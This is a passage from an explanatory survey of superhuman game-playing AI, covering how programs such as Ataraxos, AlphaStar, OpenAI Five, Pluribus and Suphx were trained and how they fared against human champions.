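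Training penalizes Ataraxos's move network, like DeepNash, for straying from a reference policy. DeepNash kept replacing its reference policy, while Ataraxos uses the same very simple one throughout: pick a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for it. The penalty and the size of each change to the network both start large and shrink during training. Large early changes make learning fast, and the strong penalty keeps the strategies from cycling. When the penalty fell too slowly, the network remained a weak player. When it fell too quickly, the network improved rapidly at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

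This training took 163 million games according to the revised preprint, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash played, and its computing cost was roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's. Part of the saving came from training only on moves that seemed to make a large difference, for better or worse. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and, to the team's surprise, improved the final network.

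The third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The team trained it on finished self-play games, where the identity of every piece was known. It predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, because separate predictions could produce an impossible army, such as one with two Marshals.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate a sample of complete boards that fit what it has seen. For each move it is considering, it plays the game forward from these boards, with the move network choosing for both sides. It stops each simulation after 40 moves, estimates who is winning, and averages the estimates. In matches it ran 1,000 such simulations, which took about 1.3 seconds per move on one GPU.

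It doesn't then play the move with the highest average. The values are right only if both players go on playing as the move network would, and a program that always chose the best-looking move would soon give an opponent something to exploit. This is the same trap that Alice fell into when she searched one move ahead in rock-paper-scissors. Ataraxos instead adjusts the network's probabilities by a limited amount. Leaving out a weaker pull towards the random reference policy, the rule is

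$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{q(a)/\eta},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the move network's probability for a move, $q(a)$ is the value the search gives it, and a larger $\eta$ keeps the result closer to the network. Suppose the network would play X 60% of the time and Y 40%, and the search values Y higher by 0.02. With $\eta=0.02$, the probability of Y rises to 64%, and X remains a serious option.

This is nearly the same calculation as a single step of training, applied to one decision. The network has already learned how to balance bluffs against honest moves, and the search only adjusts that balance slightly, so it doesn't need to model the opponent's beliefs about Ataraxos's beliefs. But one step can achieve only so much, however long the program runs.

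Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributed.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---:|
| Move network alone | 2,095 |
| Search, with guesses that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Search, with learned guesses | 2,218 |
| Search, with learned guesses but no tie to the move network | 1,733 |

The full search added 123 points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the move network alone. More than half of that gain was lost when the program did not use the opponent's play to infer the hidden pieces. When the search was not tied to the move network, the program played far worse than it did with no search, because it chose moves that worked only against the way the move network plays.

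### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world and 15 Dutch championships and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The team paid him \$1,000, plus \$100 for each win and \$50 for each draw. They also told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

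Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the players were equally strong and the games independent, the chance of at least 15 wins in the 16 decisive games would be about 0.00026. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could learn from each one, but that should have helped him. This is the first superhuman result in Stratego. It also supersedes Zhang and Sandholm's claim, repeated in their March 2026 revision, that Fog of War chess is the turn-based game with the most hidden information in which a program has surpassed people.

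In August 2025, people attending the Stratego World Championship played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. This suggests that DeepNash's 84% win rate was further below the limit set by luck and risk-taking than some had guessed in 2022. Forty games against players of mixed strength aren't enough to confirm this, though, since the 95% confidence interval for Ataraxos's win rate runs from 83% to 99%.

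Players said Ataraxos was unusually hard to read. It put strong pieces near the front and its Flag in a back corner more often than people do. It surrounded the Flag with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time. It avoided some common bluffs and made others that people think are far too risky. In bad positions, it stalled and harassed its opponents in ways some of them considered rude.

Sokota and colleagues describe no attempt to break Ataraxos as thorough as researchers' attempts to break KataGo. Their code is public, unlike Libratus's, so others can train an attacker against a copy of Ataraxos.

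Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and offered to build whatever software it needed, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works. Both programs have played the same five older programs. Ataraxos won between 97% and 99% of its games against each of them, and DeepNash won between 97.9% and 100%, which is too similar to show which program is stronger. Their results against strong human players do differ. Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 but won only one game in 20 against Ataraxos.

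### The same method in other games

Barrage Stratego is a faster version with eight pieces on each side, and chance matters more in a single game. The search was not ready at first, so the team started with the networks alone. The networks won 50-game series against the players ranked fourth and third in the world, by 29 wins to 17 and 36 to 12, with the remaining games drawn. Against Niemeijer, who was ranked first, they won only 26 to 21, which could easily be luck. The version with search then beat him 31 to 14, with five draws. A player equal to Niemeijer would win at least 31 of the 45 decisive games about 0.8% of the time, so Ataraxos is superhuman at Barrage Stratego too.

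The team also built versions of Ataraxos for two card games that aren't contests between two individuals. In Hanabi, all the players work together to play cards in the right order, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. With search, Ataraxos got the maximum score of 25 in 77.5% of its two-player games and 58% of its five-player games, and it set records for programs at every player count from two to five. In *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese game in which two players team up against a third, it beat the two strongest earlier programs over 10,000 deals each. Sokota and colleagues tested neither version against people, so these results show only that Ataraxos plays better than other programs.

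## Dropping turns: real-time games and physical races

Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds to choose each Stratego move, and the board didn't change while it decided. In StarCraft II, a computer war game in which both players give orders continuously, a battle can shift in that time. Programs for such games divide time into short steps, which are similar to turns. In 2026, an agent built this way beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a much simpler war game. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, reached only a high human level in 2019, and nobody appears to have published a better result since.

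### Three meanings of "no turns"

A game can lack turns because the players move simultaneously. In the board game Diplomacy, everyone writes orders in secret and then reveals them together, but nobody has to hurry.

A game can also have a running clock, meaning that play continues whether or not a player has decided what to do. With a chess clock, a slow player uses up time, but the position stays the same. With a running clock, a longer search means acting on older information, so a rough answer now may be better than a good one a second later.

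Finally, time can be continuous, with no smallest interval between events. This is true only of physical games, because video game software updates the game in ticks. In table tennis, the ball can arrive at any instant, and a robot that swings slightly late misses it.

### How programs put the turns back

A typical video-game agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets its next observation after the game has advanced by one or more ticks. The table shows the number of decisions in a ten-minute match for AlphaStar, the Generals.io agent, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2.

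| Program | Time between decisions | Decisions in ten minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaStar, if it acted on every tick | 45 ms | 13,300 |
| AlphaStar, on average | 370 ms | 1,600 |
| OpenAI Five | 133 ms | 4,500 |
| Generals.io agent | 500 ms | 1,200 |

A chess player makes about 40 decisions in a typical game. AlphaStar has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, so 1,600 decisions allow about $10^{42{,}000}$ sequences for one player, compared with $10^{123}$ for both players in chess. This comparison overstates the difficulty, since many of AlphaStar's actions have nearly the same effect. Still, none of the three programs searches during play, and each picks its actions directly from a policy network.

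Short time steps let an agent react quickly, but they split the game into more decisions, which makes it harder to work out which of them led to the final win or loss. AlphaStar partly avoids this tradeoff by choosing, with each action, how long to wait before observing the game again. It can skip several seconds when little is happening, but then it reacts late if something unexpected occurs.

Dividing a real-time game into steps doesn't pause it while the agent chooses an action. In live games, AlphaStar's actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after it received an observation. The training games had no such delay.

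### AlphaStar

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds bases, develops technology and can control hundreds of units, but sees only what is near their own forces. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of AlphaStar, which learned in two stages.

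In the first stage, it learned to imitate people. The team trained a network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict what the player would do next, then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. With this training alone, the network rated above 84% of human players.

Imitation mattered because random exploration would almost never find some good strategies. For example, a program that has learned to fight well with ground units does worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. It therefore stops building them, even though they might have won the game after thousands more correct actions. To keep AlphaStar close to human play throughout the second stage, the team penalised it for drifting from the imitator's probabilities and, in some games, rewarded it for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game. In a shorter test on one map, the full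 method reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Without any human data, it reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent.

The second stage was reinforcement learning in a league of programs. Plain self-play can cycle, because a program that learns to beat its latest copy may forget how to beat an older one. In the test, a program trained by self-play alone was rated almost as highly as one trained against the team's mixture of current and past opponents, but it forgot more.

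The league had three kinds of program. Main agents tried to beat every program in the league. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, looking for weaknesses. League exploiters looked for strategies that no program in the league could handle. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, and the team periodically reset exploiters to the human imitator so that they would look for something new. Researchers later attacked KataGo with a similar adversary, but AlphaStar had trained against its adversaries.

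Main agents spent about a third of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past opponents, chosen according to how much trouble they caused. If agent $A$ is training, it meets opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{(1-P[A\text{ beats }B])^p}{\sum_C (1-P[A\text{ beats }C])^p},$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With $p=2$ and three opponents that $A$ beats 95%, 70% and 50% of the time, $A$ would play them in about 1%, 26% and 73% of these games. An opponent that $A$ always beats drops out altogether.

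Adding main exploiters to the test league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. These ratings don't show cycles like the one among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs. Among the final Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues found about three million such cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

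Training the twelve agents took 44 days on 32 TPUs each, or about 46 years of TPU time in total. Each agent had 16,000 matches running at once. A trained agent needed only one consumer graphics card to play a match.

### Speed or strategy?

The first public results came from an earlier version of AlphaStar, which in December 2018 won five games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional playing Protoss instead of his usual Zerg, and five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players. This version saw everything its units could see, anywhere on the map, at once, while a human has to move a camera around.

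DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), argued that the program won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. A version limited to a camera view was almost as strong on the team's internal ratings, but MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019, when it had trained for only seven days.

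Average action rates are a misleading measure of speed because a human professional gives many commands that do nothing, while a program can save its actions for a fight. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note saying that TLO's keyboard use had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's peak rate over five seconds was 495 actions a minute, lower than MaNa's 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, giving precise commands to individual units.

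In matches between human professionals, combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and Korzekwa doubted that anyone had clearly passed 450 with combat commands alone. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times. It never won with a peak much below 500, while one professional won a match with a combat peak of 215. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than many critics believed.

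Some critics gave much higher figures. An analysis linked in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* put the bursts at more than 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds. The figures may differ partly because of how actions are counted, since the game's own counter can count one of AlphaStar's actions as up to three.

DeepMind limited the final version of the program to 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements, and gave it a camera view, according to its second *AlphaStar* announcement (October 2019). TLO, who was by then a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, helped design the limits and said the program's control no longer felt superhuman. Vinyals and colleagues also found that loosening the action limit during training made the program slightly worse, possibly because it focused on perfecting fights and learned fewer strategies. That is some evidence that a program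 doesn't need extreme speed to play well, but it can't show how the games against MaNa would have gone at human speed.

### How good the final version was

AlphaStar then played anonymously on the European server of Battle.net, StarCraft's official matchmaking service. It was rated 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players, which left between 100 and 200 people rated higher on that server alone.

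TLO was one of them, with a rating of about 6,335. The gap between TLO and the Protoss version is too small to show which was stronger, because the final version played only 30 games with each race, enough to determine a rating only to within about 250 points against opponents of similar strength. The games also didn't test whether people would learn to beat it, since opponents didn't know who they were playing and rarely had the chance to try again. After the tighter limits came in, MaNa said that a professional could still see some of the system's weaknesses.

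This is human-level play by the standard used here. The main published attempt to follow it, *TStarBot-X* (2020), reports that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods failed with far less compute, so its developers needed new techniques. They tested their program, which played only as Zerg, against players in the top two leagues, Master and Grandmaster, so the results don't show that it could beat the world's best. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still treats AlphaStar as the leading StarCraft II program, but its description of AlphaStar as dominating one-on-one play goes beyond the program's ladder results.

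### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five, described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), used five copies of a network, one for each hero. The network started from random play and used no human games. It played its current self in about 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest.

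The program trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. The developers kept changing the network and the game, and found ways to continue training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

A game of Dota often lasts 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone would say little about any one of them. OpenAI added smaller rewards for things such as earning gold, gaining experience and killing enemies, with penalties for dying. To stop the heroes from competing with their own teammates for these rewards, the developers gave hero $i$

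$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the hero's own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. They started with a low $\tau$, so that each hero could learn from the results of its own actions, and raised it as training went on. They also subtracted the enemy team's average, which kept the game zero-sum.

Matches used a reduced version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and some items left out. Hand-written code handled some tasks, such as buying most items. The program read the game's state directly and received everything visible to its team at once.

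In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. An evenly matched team would also win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The public then played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five over several days and won 42. That record rules out luck, but few of those opponents were near OG's level.

OpenAI trained a second version from scratch in two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG. The second version was probably superhuman under the restricted rules, but the evidence is indirect because it never played the champions. For that reason, and because the designers simplified the game, Dota is a weaker case for dropping the assumption of turns than a game with a long match under normal rules.

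### Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Every half-second, each player can move one stack of army units to a neighbouring square, and both moves happen at the same time. When armies meet, the smaller number is subtracted from the larger. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each side has.

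The program comes from Charles University and the Czech Technical University in Prague. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it entirely through games against its current self, without human games or a league. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

An earlier program by the same lead developer needed much more help. Straka (2026) recounts in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that it began by imitating 16,320 human games. Further training by self-play made it aggressive but easy to defend against. Rewards for land and army size, and a small pool of past opponents, then got it into the top 25, but it still won only about a tenth of its games against the best human players. Straka blamed the lack of practice games. The old simulator ran about 3,500 turns a second, while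 a new one on a GPU runs tens of millions.

A program that moves at random on a full-size map almost never captures the enemy general, so it has little to learn from. Straka and colleagues started the two generals only 2 to 6 squares apart. Each time the program won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent moving at random, they moved the generals further apart, in five stages ending at the normal distance of 17 or more squares.

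Two additions that took little compute also helped. Like Ataraxos, the program trained only on the moves that seemed to matter most, about a quarter of them, which roughly halved the time for each round of training. The version that played people used an average of the network's weights over about the last thousand rounds, which was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest weights near the end of training. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains ways of handling opponents that the newest version no longer meets. AlphaStar used its league partly for the same purpose.

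The final run took seven days on four GPUs. AlphaStar's took about 600 times as many chip-days, on older chips.

From April to June 2026, the program played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder, won 82.5% of them, and placed first in all ten weekly rankings. The ladder record alone leaves some doubt, because some ways of recalculating the ratings give another player a substantial chance of being just as good. The program's direct matches against the two top humans are more convincing. By September it led Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18.

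An equal player would have less than a one in $10^{14}$ chance of winning at least 189 of 256 games. The chance of winning at least 32 of 50 is about 3%, so that result is only suggestive. Both opponents knew they were playing a program, and it didn't change between games, so Mithraaaa had 256 chances to find a weakness. Few tests of a superhuman program have given one expert so much practice against it. The assumption of turns therefore counts as dropped, at least for simultaneous moves and a clock that ticks every half-second.

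Speed matters less here than in the StarCraft matches because each side can make only one move per tick, which rules out bursts of moves. But the program needed only about 32 milliseconds to choose a move on a laptop without a GPU, so it had time to spare, while its human opponents had to think quickly. They might do better with a minute per move.

### How much of StarCraft is left

Generals.io keeps several things that make StarCraft hard. Players have to choose between growing and fighting, find out what the enemy is doing, and commit to plans that take hundreds of moves to produce results. The program seems to track what it can't see. After the armies have met but before the program has found the enemy general, one part of its network gives the most weight to the three-by-three block of squares containing the general, or one next to it, 79% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing.

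The scale is very different, though.

| | Generals.io | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per decision | At most 4,761 | About $10^{26}$ |
| Typical game | About 730 decisions in self-play | About 1,600 decisions in ten minutes |
| Forces | One kind of unit | Many kinds, with different strengths |
| Each decision moves | One stack, by one square | Any selection of units, to anywhere on the map |
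| Enemy's total strength | On the scoreboard | Hidden |
| Simulator | Up to 43 million turns a second on one GPU | About 4,200 processor cores for each agent in training |

The row on forces may matter most. In StarCraft, army A can beat army B, and B can beat army C, yet C can beat A. DeepMind built a league largely because of such cycles. Generals.io has only one kind of unit, so cycles have fewer ways to arise. Plain self-play may work there because practice takes so little compute, or because the game is less prone to cycles. The experiments don't separate these explanations, and nobody has a StarCraft simulator fast enough to repeat them there.

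Straka published the code, and others soon built on it. By the time of that account, the program had fallen to second place on the ladder.

### Racing in a simulator

In car racing, the program also has to control a vehicle at the limit of its grip, where a small timing error can send it off the road. Gran Turismo Sophy, from Sony AI, does this in a PlayStation racing game known for its realistic physics. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

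Sophy chooses its steering and acceleration ten times a second. It trained on PlayStation consoles, which ran the game only in real time, so the team used many at once. Within a day or two it was faster than most human players, but its best lap times took more than another week and over 45,000 hours of driving.

The developers rewarded Sophy mostly for progress along the track. To race well, it had to overtake without causing collisions as well as drive fast, and racing officials judge blame partly by unwritten rules. The developers also penalised collisions and had it practise specific situations, such as passing a car on a bend.

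In July 2021, Sophy beat top drivers' lap times on three tracks when it raced alone. But four Sophy cars lost a team event to four of the best human drivers, 86 points to 70. After further training, they won the rematch in October, 104 to 52. The game is itself a simulator, so Sophy never had to move from simulation to a physical car. It also received the exact positions of its own car and nearby cars, information that no real racing car has.

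### Drones

A real drone flies in continuous time rather than in discrete steps, and its cameras and motors don't behave exactly like the simulated ones. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes how Swift, a small racing drone from the University of Zurich, moved from simulation to real flight.

1. The team trained a policy in a simulator, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer.
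2. They flew the real drone with that policy for about 50 seconds in total, while cameras around the hall recorded exactly where it was.
3. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions. This gave them one model of the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position, and another of the errors in the simulated flight.
4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy a little more.

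During races, Swift used only the drone's own camera and motion sensors. It acted about 100 times a second and responded within about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. Like a video-game agent, it divided time into steps, but the steps were so short that little could happen between them.

Swift raced three human champions around a course of seven gates. It won 15 of 25 races and had the fastest time by half a second. An equally skilled pilot would win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time, so the score doesn't establish that Swift was better. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent and four from hitting a gate. It was faster than the champions when nothing went wrong, but less able to cope when something did. It had also trained only for that course, and a change in the lighting could disrupt its vision.

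In April 2025 a drone flown by software from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in knockout races in Abu Dhabi. The competition's organisers designed the course and supplied the drone. Delft's network commanded the motors directly, whereas Swift's chose a total thrust and a speed of rotation, which a conventional controller turned into motor commands. A knockout has too few races to rule out luck, so the assumption of turns counts as partly dropped for drone racing.

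### Table tennis

In table tennis, the opponent keeps varying the spin and speed of the ball, and a robot has well under a second to read them, get its arm into place and choose a return. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot that uses one set of networks to carry out particular strokes. Another part of the program chooses among the strokes, using what it has learned about each one and the opponent.

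The team started with recordings of balls hit by people and trained the robot in a simulator to return them. They then repeatedly had it play people, added the new balls to the collection and retrained it. Each round made the simulated balls more like real ones. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones.

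In April 2026, Sony AI described a much stronger robot, Ace, in *Nature*. Ace also learned its strokes in a simulator, and it uses fast cameras around the table to measure the ball's spin. In matches under official rules in April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals it faced. Sony says Ace has since beaten professionals.

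## More than two players, and partly shared interests

Table tennis, like chess and two-player poker, is a two-player zero-sum game, where an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. That guarantee fails with three or more players, and in a different way when players can gain together. Even so, a program has beaten elite professionals at six-player poker. In Diplomacy, where players need allies, programs have reached only human level in published results.

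### What the guarantee depends on

Suppose Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game that favours neither of them, and their strategies form an equilibrium. Both break even on average, and Bob can't gain by changing his strategy. Since Alice loses only what Bob gains, her strategy won't lose on average whatever he does, so she doesn't need to know anything about him.

When Carol joins the game, Bob still can't gain by changing his strategy alone in an equilibrium. But he may be able to change it in a way that hurts Alice and helps Carol without lowering his own payoff. Bob and Carol may also both change strategies at once, and the definition of equilibrium covers only one player changing at a time.

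If players each choose an equilibrium independently, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously pick points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, and so is any rotation of it, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

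In this example, the ring is a clock face, and each player's score is the distance in hours to the nearest other player. Alice, Bob and Carol each work out an exact equilibrium without consulting the others, and each plays their own part in the one they found.

| Player | Equilibrium chosen | Point played | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alice | 12, 4 and 8 o'clock | 12 | 1 |
| Bob | 1, 5 and 9 o'clock | 5 | 5 |
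| Carol | 3, 7 and 11 o'clock | 11 | 1 |

If they had all chosen the same equilibrium, everyone would have scored 4. Subtracting the group's average from each score makes the game zero-sum, and equal spacing is still an equilibrium, now worth 0 to everyone. Their actual choices would give Alice and Carol −1.33 each and Bob +2.67, so two players lose even though all three play exact equilibrium strategies. If each player picks an equilibrium at random, their nearest rival is on average two hours away instead of four.

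Equilibria are also harder to find outside two-player zero-sum games. No known algorithm for finding them stays fast as the game grows, even for two players whose interests aren't completely opposed. Any such two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a player who makes no decisions and loses whatever the other two gain in total, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard.

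Self-play can fail when players share interests, even if there are only two of them. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a point if both keep left or both keep right. Either convention is an equilibrium. A program trained by self-play will settle on one of them, perhaps left, and get a perfect score with copies of itself. If people keep right, it will score nothing with them, and more self-play won't help. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A program that learned to communicate only by talking to itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

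### Pluribus

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm, who had built Libratus, introduced Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed to beat elite professionals in practice rather than to find an equilibrium.

Pluribus computed its blueprint strategy by counterfactual regret minimization, using games between six copies of itself and no human games. Play in the first rounds is close to random, and in the basic method these rounds keep influencing the strategy for a long time. To reduce this influence, Pluribus gave round $t$ a weight of $t$ early in training. After 1,000 rounds, this cuts the first round's share of the total weight from one in 1,000 to about one in 500,000.

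Libratus could search to the end of a hand, but with six players that takes too much computation. Pluribus stops earlier, as Modicum did, and assumes that every remaining player, itself included, can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. Modicum let only its opponent choose. Like the two-player programs, Pluribus also plans for all the cards it might hold, not just the ones it has.

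Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about \$144. Libratus's blueprint had taken nearly 500 times as many core-hours. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary server processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, roughly half the time professionals take.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, with 10,000 hands in each. In the first, one copy played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than \$1 million at poker. The players kept the same aliases for all 12 days, so they could study each other's habits, and they shared \$50,000 according to their results. Pluribus lost chips in this match but came out 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands ahead after AIVAT removed much of the luck.

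In the second format, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands after the same correction, with a standard error of 1.5. The copies couldn't deliberately team up, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and doesn't adapt to them. But they all played the same strategy, so their play may have fit together better than that of five strangers would.

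Neither result is overwhelming evidence alone, but if Pluribus only broke even against these players, the chance of getting both would be well under 1%. The two-player assumption therefore counts as dropped.

Counterfactual regret minimization has a weaker guarantee that holds in every finite game. Over a long enough run, a player does on average as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. But the opponents in training are copies of the program, so this guarantee doesn't show how the program will do against people.

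The explanation probably lies in poker itself. The rules forbid players from teaming up, and a player rarely needs anyone's help to win a pot. Players also fold often, so many hands come down to two people playing something close to a two-player zero-sum game. A strategy that is hard for copies of itself to exploit is likely to be hard for strangers to exploit too. In the Lemonade Stand Game, by contrast, success depends on how well a player's strategy fits with the others'.

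### Four-player mahjong

In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, and the first to complete a hand of four sets and a pair wins the round. Each player holds up to 13 hidden tiles. Li, Koyamada and colleagues calculate in *Suphx* (2020) that more than $10^{48}$ arrangements of the hidden tiles are typically consistent with what a player can see. Players can also claim a discard out of turn. That makes it hard to build a regular game tree, so the search methods of AlphaGo and Pluribus don't directly apply.

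Microsoft's program Suphx began by imitating top players on Tenhou, the most popular site for Japanese mahjong. It then improved by self-play, with two additions.

The first deals with scoring. A game has 8 to 12 rounds, and only the final placing counts. A player who is far ahead may sensibly let the last-placed player win the final round, so a round's score is a poor measure of how well someone played it. The team trained a network $\Phi$ to predict the final reward from the rounds so far, and rewarded Suphx in round $k$ by the change in that prediction, $\Phi(x^k)-\Phi(x^{k-1})$, where $x^k$ describes the game up to the end of round $k$.

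The second addition deals with hidden tiles. The team first trained a player that could see every tile, then randomly hid more and more of this extra information until none was left. Training a normal player to copy the all-seeing one had worked badly, because the all-seeing player's moves relied on facts the normal player couldn't know.

| Player | Games | Long-run rank (dan) | Finished last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
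| Suphx | 5,760 | 8.74 | 18.7% |
| Top humans, combined | 8,031 | 7.46 | 20.5% |
| NAGA, an earlier program | 9,649 | 6.64 | 21.1% |
| Bakuuchi, an earlier program | 30,516 | 6.59 | 22.4% |

The top humans in the table had all reached 10 dan, a rank only a little over 100 players had ever achieved. If the games are independent, a gap as large as the one between their last-place rate and Suphx's would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But Suphx didn't play a match against them. Tenhou kept programs out of its strongest room, so Li and colleagues compared results from a weaker room, where these humans played only occasionally. Suphx was probably better than they were at beating that room's players, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have beaten these humans directly.

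Later programs have reached the same rank. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* lists a newer NAGA result and LuckyJ, from the Chinese company Tencent, and reports that LuckyJ has also beaten human professionals. The program JueJong beat a human champion at the two-player version of international mahjong in 2022, but *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) describes the four-player version as still unsolved.

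### Hanabi

Hanabi, the cooperative card game that Ataraxos also played, has no opponents. Players can communicate only through a limited number of hints about the colour or number of each other's cards, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero out of 25. If Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red, she might mean that he should play it now or that he should keep it, and either convention works if both players use it.

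Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested programs with four kinds of partner in two-player games. One kind was the human-like bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from more than 100,000 games between people. Another was Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows written conventions popular with human players.

| Program | Its own copy | Same method, separate training | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi |
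|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play score nine points lower in Hanabi when their partner comes from another run of the same training. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) found similar gaps for standard methods in games with three to five players. Ataraxos's record Hanabi scores also come from teams made up of its own copies.

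Extra randomness during training almost eliminates the gap between runs, because it discourages arbitrary conventions. But the resulting programs do worse with the human-like bots than programs trained by ordinary self-play. They converge on a way of playing that people don't use. Programs trained with off-belief learning, which restricts how a program may interpret its partner's earlier moves, do much better with those bots but still can't follow Will-Hanabi's conventions.

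The language models in the table wrote programs to play the games instead of playing them directly. Each model had up to two hours to write its program, test it with a copy and revise it. When Chirra and colleagues gave the models the written conventions, the models wrote programs that could work with Will-Hanabi. For the last row, the team trained a neural network by self-play while pulling it towards the moves that the written program would make. The network scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the 21.1 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself.

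These models could recall most of the written conventions without help, earning 83% to 89% of the points on a test of them, so human knowledge reached the programs through the models' training even when nobody supplied it. The human-like bots still score 23.8 with copies of themselves, two points more than with the best program in the table.

Hanabi is cooperative, so programs can't meet the usual standard for superhuman play by beating human opponents. A high score also may not mean that people like playing with a program. In a study with human players, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that the team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked the program. The program's scores when it played with copies and near-copies of itself were weak to moderate predictors.

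### The rules of Diplomacy

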